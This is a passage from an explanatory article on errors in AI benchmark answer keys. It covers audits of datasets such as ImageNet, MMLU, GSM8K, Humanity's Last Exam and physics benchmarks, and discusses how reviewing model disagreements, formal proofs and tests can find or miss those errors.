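| Errors where the key is wrong (300 questions) | 3 | 150 |
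| True error rate | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Recorded error rate | 4.0% | 3.4% |

Model B makes more than three times as many errors but gets the better score. A very high score can therefore be a sign that a model is reproducing errors in the answer key. *TamilEOT* estimates that 97.1% of its own labels are right, and notes that a model with a measured accuracy much higher than that would be agreeing with the labeller's errors.

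### Audits of older benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used sets of images, text and sound. In each set, they flagged examples where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label. Five paid workers then examined each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they examined a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

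On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets the researchers studied in detail. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did and matched the corrected labels less often, much like model B. If the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, had been about six percentage points higher, a small model would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels, while the original labels would still have favoured the larger one.

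This method finds an error only if a model disagrees with the answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), people instead rechecked a subset of MMLU by hand, tracing questions to their original source where they could. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that the recheck found errors in 6.49% of the questions.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, wanted "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough that a perfect model would score 100%. They gave several leading models questions from 15 benchmarks that many researchers considered solved, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they removed 26 of 300 questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. One problem mentioned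 ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

In GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions was larger than the leading models' recorded error rates, so the models must have received credit on some of the faulty questions. Cleaning up the questions also exposed real failures that researchers had been dismissing as errors in the answer key. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model tested in early 2025 answered every question correctly.

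### Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

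Phan and colleagues checked such questions themselves in response and estimated an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one expert disputed, so much of the gap between the two audits came from how many experts had to dispute a question before it counted as an error.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the exam. The makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a question with a wrong key easily meets that condition because a correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them (5%) with a wrong key, and the models find the true answer 90% of the time. The models fail 95 of the 950 sound questions and appear to fail all 50 with wrong keys. The finished exam then has 145 questions, 50 of which (34%) have wrong keys.

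For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside specialists, repeated attempts by AI models, and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't count towards a model's score. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the items where they changed the question or the answer, and from 33% to 43% on all the questions without images.

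### Who was wrong in physics

Ansari and colleagues audited physics questions from six benchmarks. In four of them, graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to 250 of 502 questions. Doctoral students in physics reviewed all 250:

| What had gone wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or wrong key | 143 |
| Right answer that the grader failed to recognise | 95 |
| Real error by the model | 12 |

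In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6·P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave the model no marks.

The model's error rate cannot be calculated as 12 real errors in 502, or 2.4%, because nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers, which is the flaw of discrepant analysis. On two of the benchmarks, the model also had up to five attempts at each question, and reviewers saw only the questions it had failed every time. Reviewers found eight real errors among the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but when the model tried the surviving questions again, it was wrong in 21% of attempts.

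Discarding faulty questions can raise a score by itself. Of those 202 questions, the model had passed 104 and failed 98. The audit discarded 86 of the failures, leaving 116 questions, of which the model had already passed 90%. Discarding any 86 of the 98 failures would have raised the score by the same amount. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding, which may have swayed them. When two reviewers judged the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review decided the result.

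CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, provides stronger evidence. Experts reviewed every question, whatever the model had answered, and were supposed to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's recorded error rate then fell from 39% to 13% on almost the same set of questions. A similar review of 56 questions from CritPt, another physics benchmark, found faults in 21.

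### The case of TheoPhysEval

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right.

At first Astra seemed to have done worse, because several more of its answers differed from the key. The researchers rechecked those problems with the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. The specialists corrected them, and in every case Astra's answer turned out to be right. The paper doesn't give the number of cases. If there were four, the original key would have given Astra an error rate of 10% instead of 2%.

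No outside adjudicator took part, and the specialists presumably knew that the AI had disagreed with them. The outcome is still convincing because the researchers had asked for numerical results that were hard to guess. Two calculations that reach the same result are unlikely to both be wrong, unless they share a faulty formula or assumption. Agreement on a yes/no question would have been much weaker evidence.

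The paper describes no similar review of the answers that matched the key from the start. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an AI's mistake could have entered the key, and Astra could then have earned a mark by making the same mistake. Even the one remaining failure is debatable. The problem asked for an equation that would reproduce a given curve. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution plays on the wording of the question.

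### Using AI to find errors in the key

Disagreement with a strong model is a good guide to where a key is wrong. In the earlier example, Model A disagrees with the key on 397 questions, and the key is wrong on 300 of them. An expert who reviews those 397 will find a wrong key in about three out of four, compared with three in a hundred among questions chosen at random. This approach has worked in real audits too. The physics reviewers found that a faulty question or key caused 57% of the rejections. In *TamilEOT*, the listener's three mistakes were found because all seven AI models disagreed with the listener.

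The same procedure underestimates model B's error rate. B disagrees with the key on 344 questions, and reviewing them reveals only 150 of the key's 300 wrong answers. B's recorded error rate then falls to 1.9%, although its true rate is still 3.4%. Consulting several models helps only to the extent that they don't share mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues call their count of faulty questions a lower bound for this reason, and Zhai and colleagues do not accept agreement among models as proof that a key is right.

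The remedy is again to check some of the agreements. B agrees with the key on 9,656 questions, and a random sample of 500 of them would contain about eight wrong answers. That is enough to show that the review of disagreements missed some errors, but too few to estimate precisely how many.

An AI can also inspect the question, the answer key and the grading program without waiting for a model to fail. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an AI auditor do this for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported a major fault in 25.7%. People checked 56 of the reported faults and fully confirmed 73%. The 25.7% is therefore another error rate recorded by a fallible rater, and the auditor is better used to point experts to likely faults than to replace them.

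### Proofs and tests

Some answers can be checked without relying on a rater's opinion. In mathematics, a person or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean then verifies every step. This works even for open problems, which have no answer key. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and released a formal proof with it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If it leaves out a difficult condition, the program may correctly verify a proof of an easier theorem.

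Evaluators can check AI-written software by running it against a set of tests. The computer reliably reports whether the code passes, but a person chose the tests, which may require something that the instructions never mentioned. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used AI models to look for such conflicts in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. They found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions called for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the test checked for the drugs' ordinary names, so a program that followed the instructions would fail.

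Tests can also accept faulty code, as a user with a low catch rate does. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite a finding that 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, had insufficient tests. People had already screened the benchmark for unreliable tasks, and OpenAI later stopped using it in its own evaluations.

No proof or test can settle whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, or whether a summary is fair to the original. Benchmarks in such fields rely on human judgement for their answer keys, so they may contain more errors. The AI auditor reported major faults in 13% of mathematics tasks and 14% of coding tasks, but in 42% of medical tasks. Physics falls in between, since a program can compare Astra's number with the key's, but the key's number came from a specialist's own calculation.
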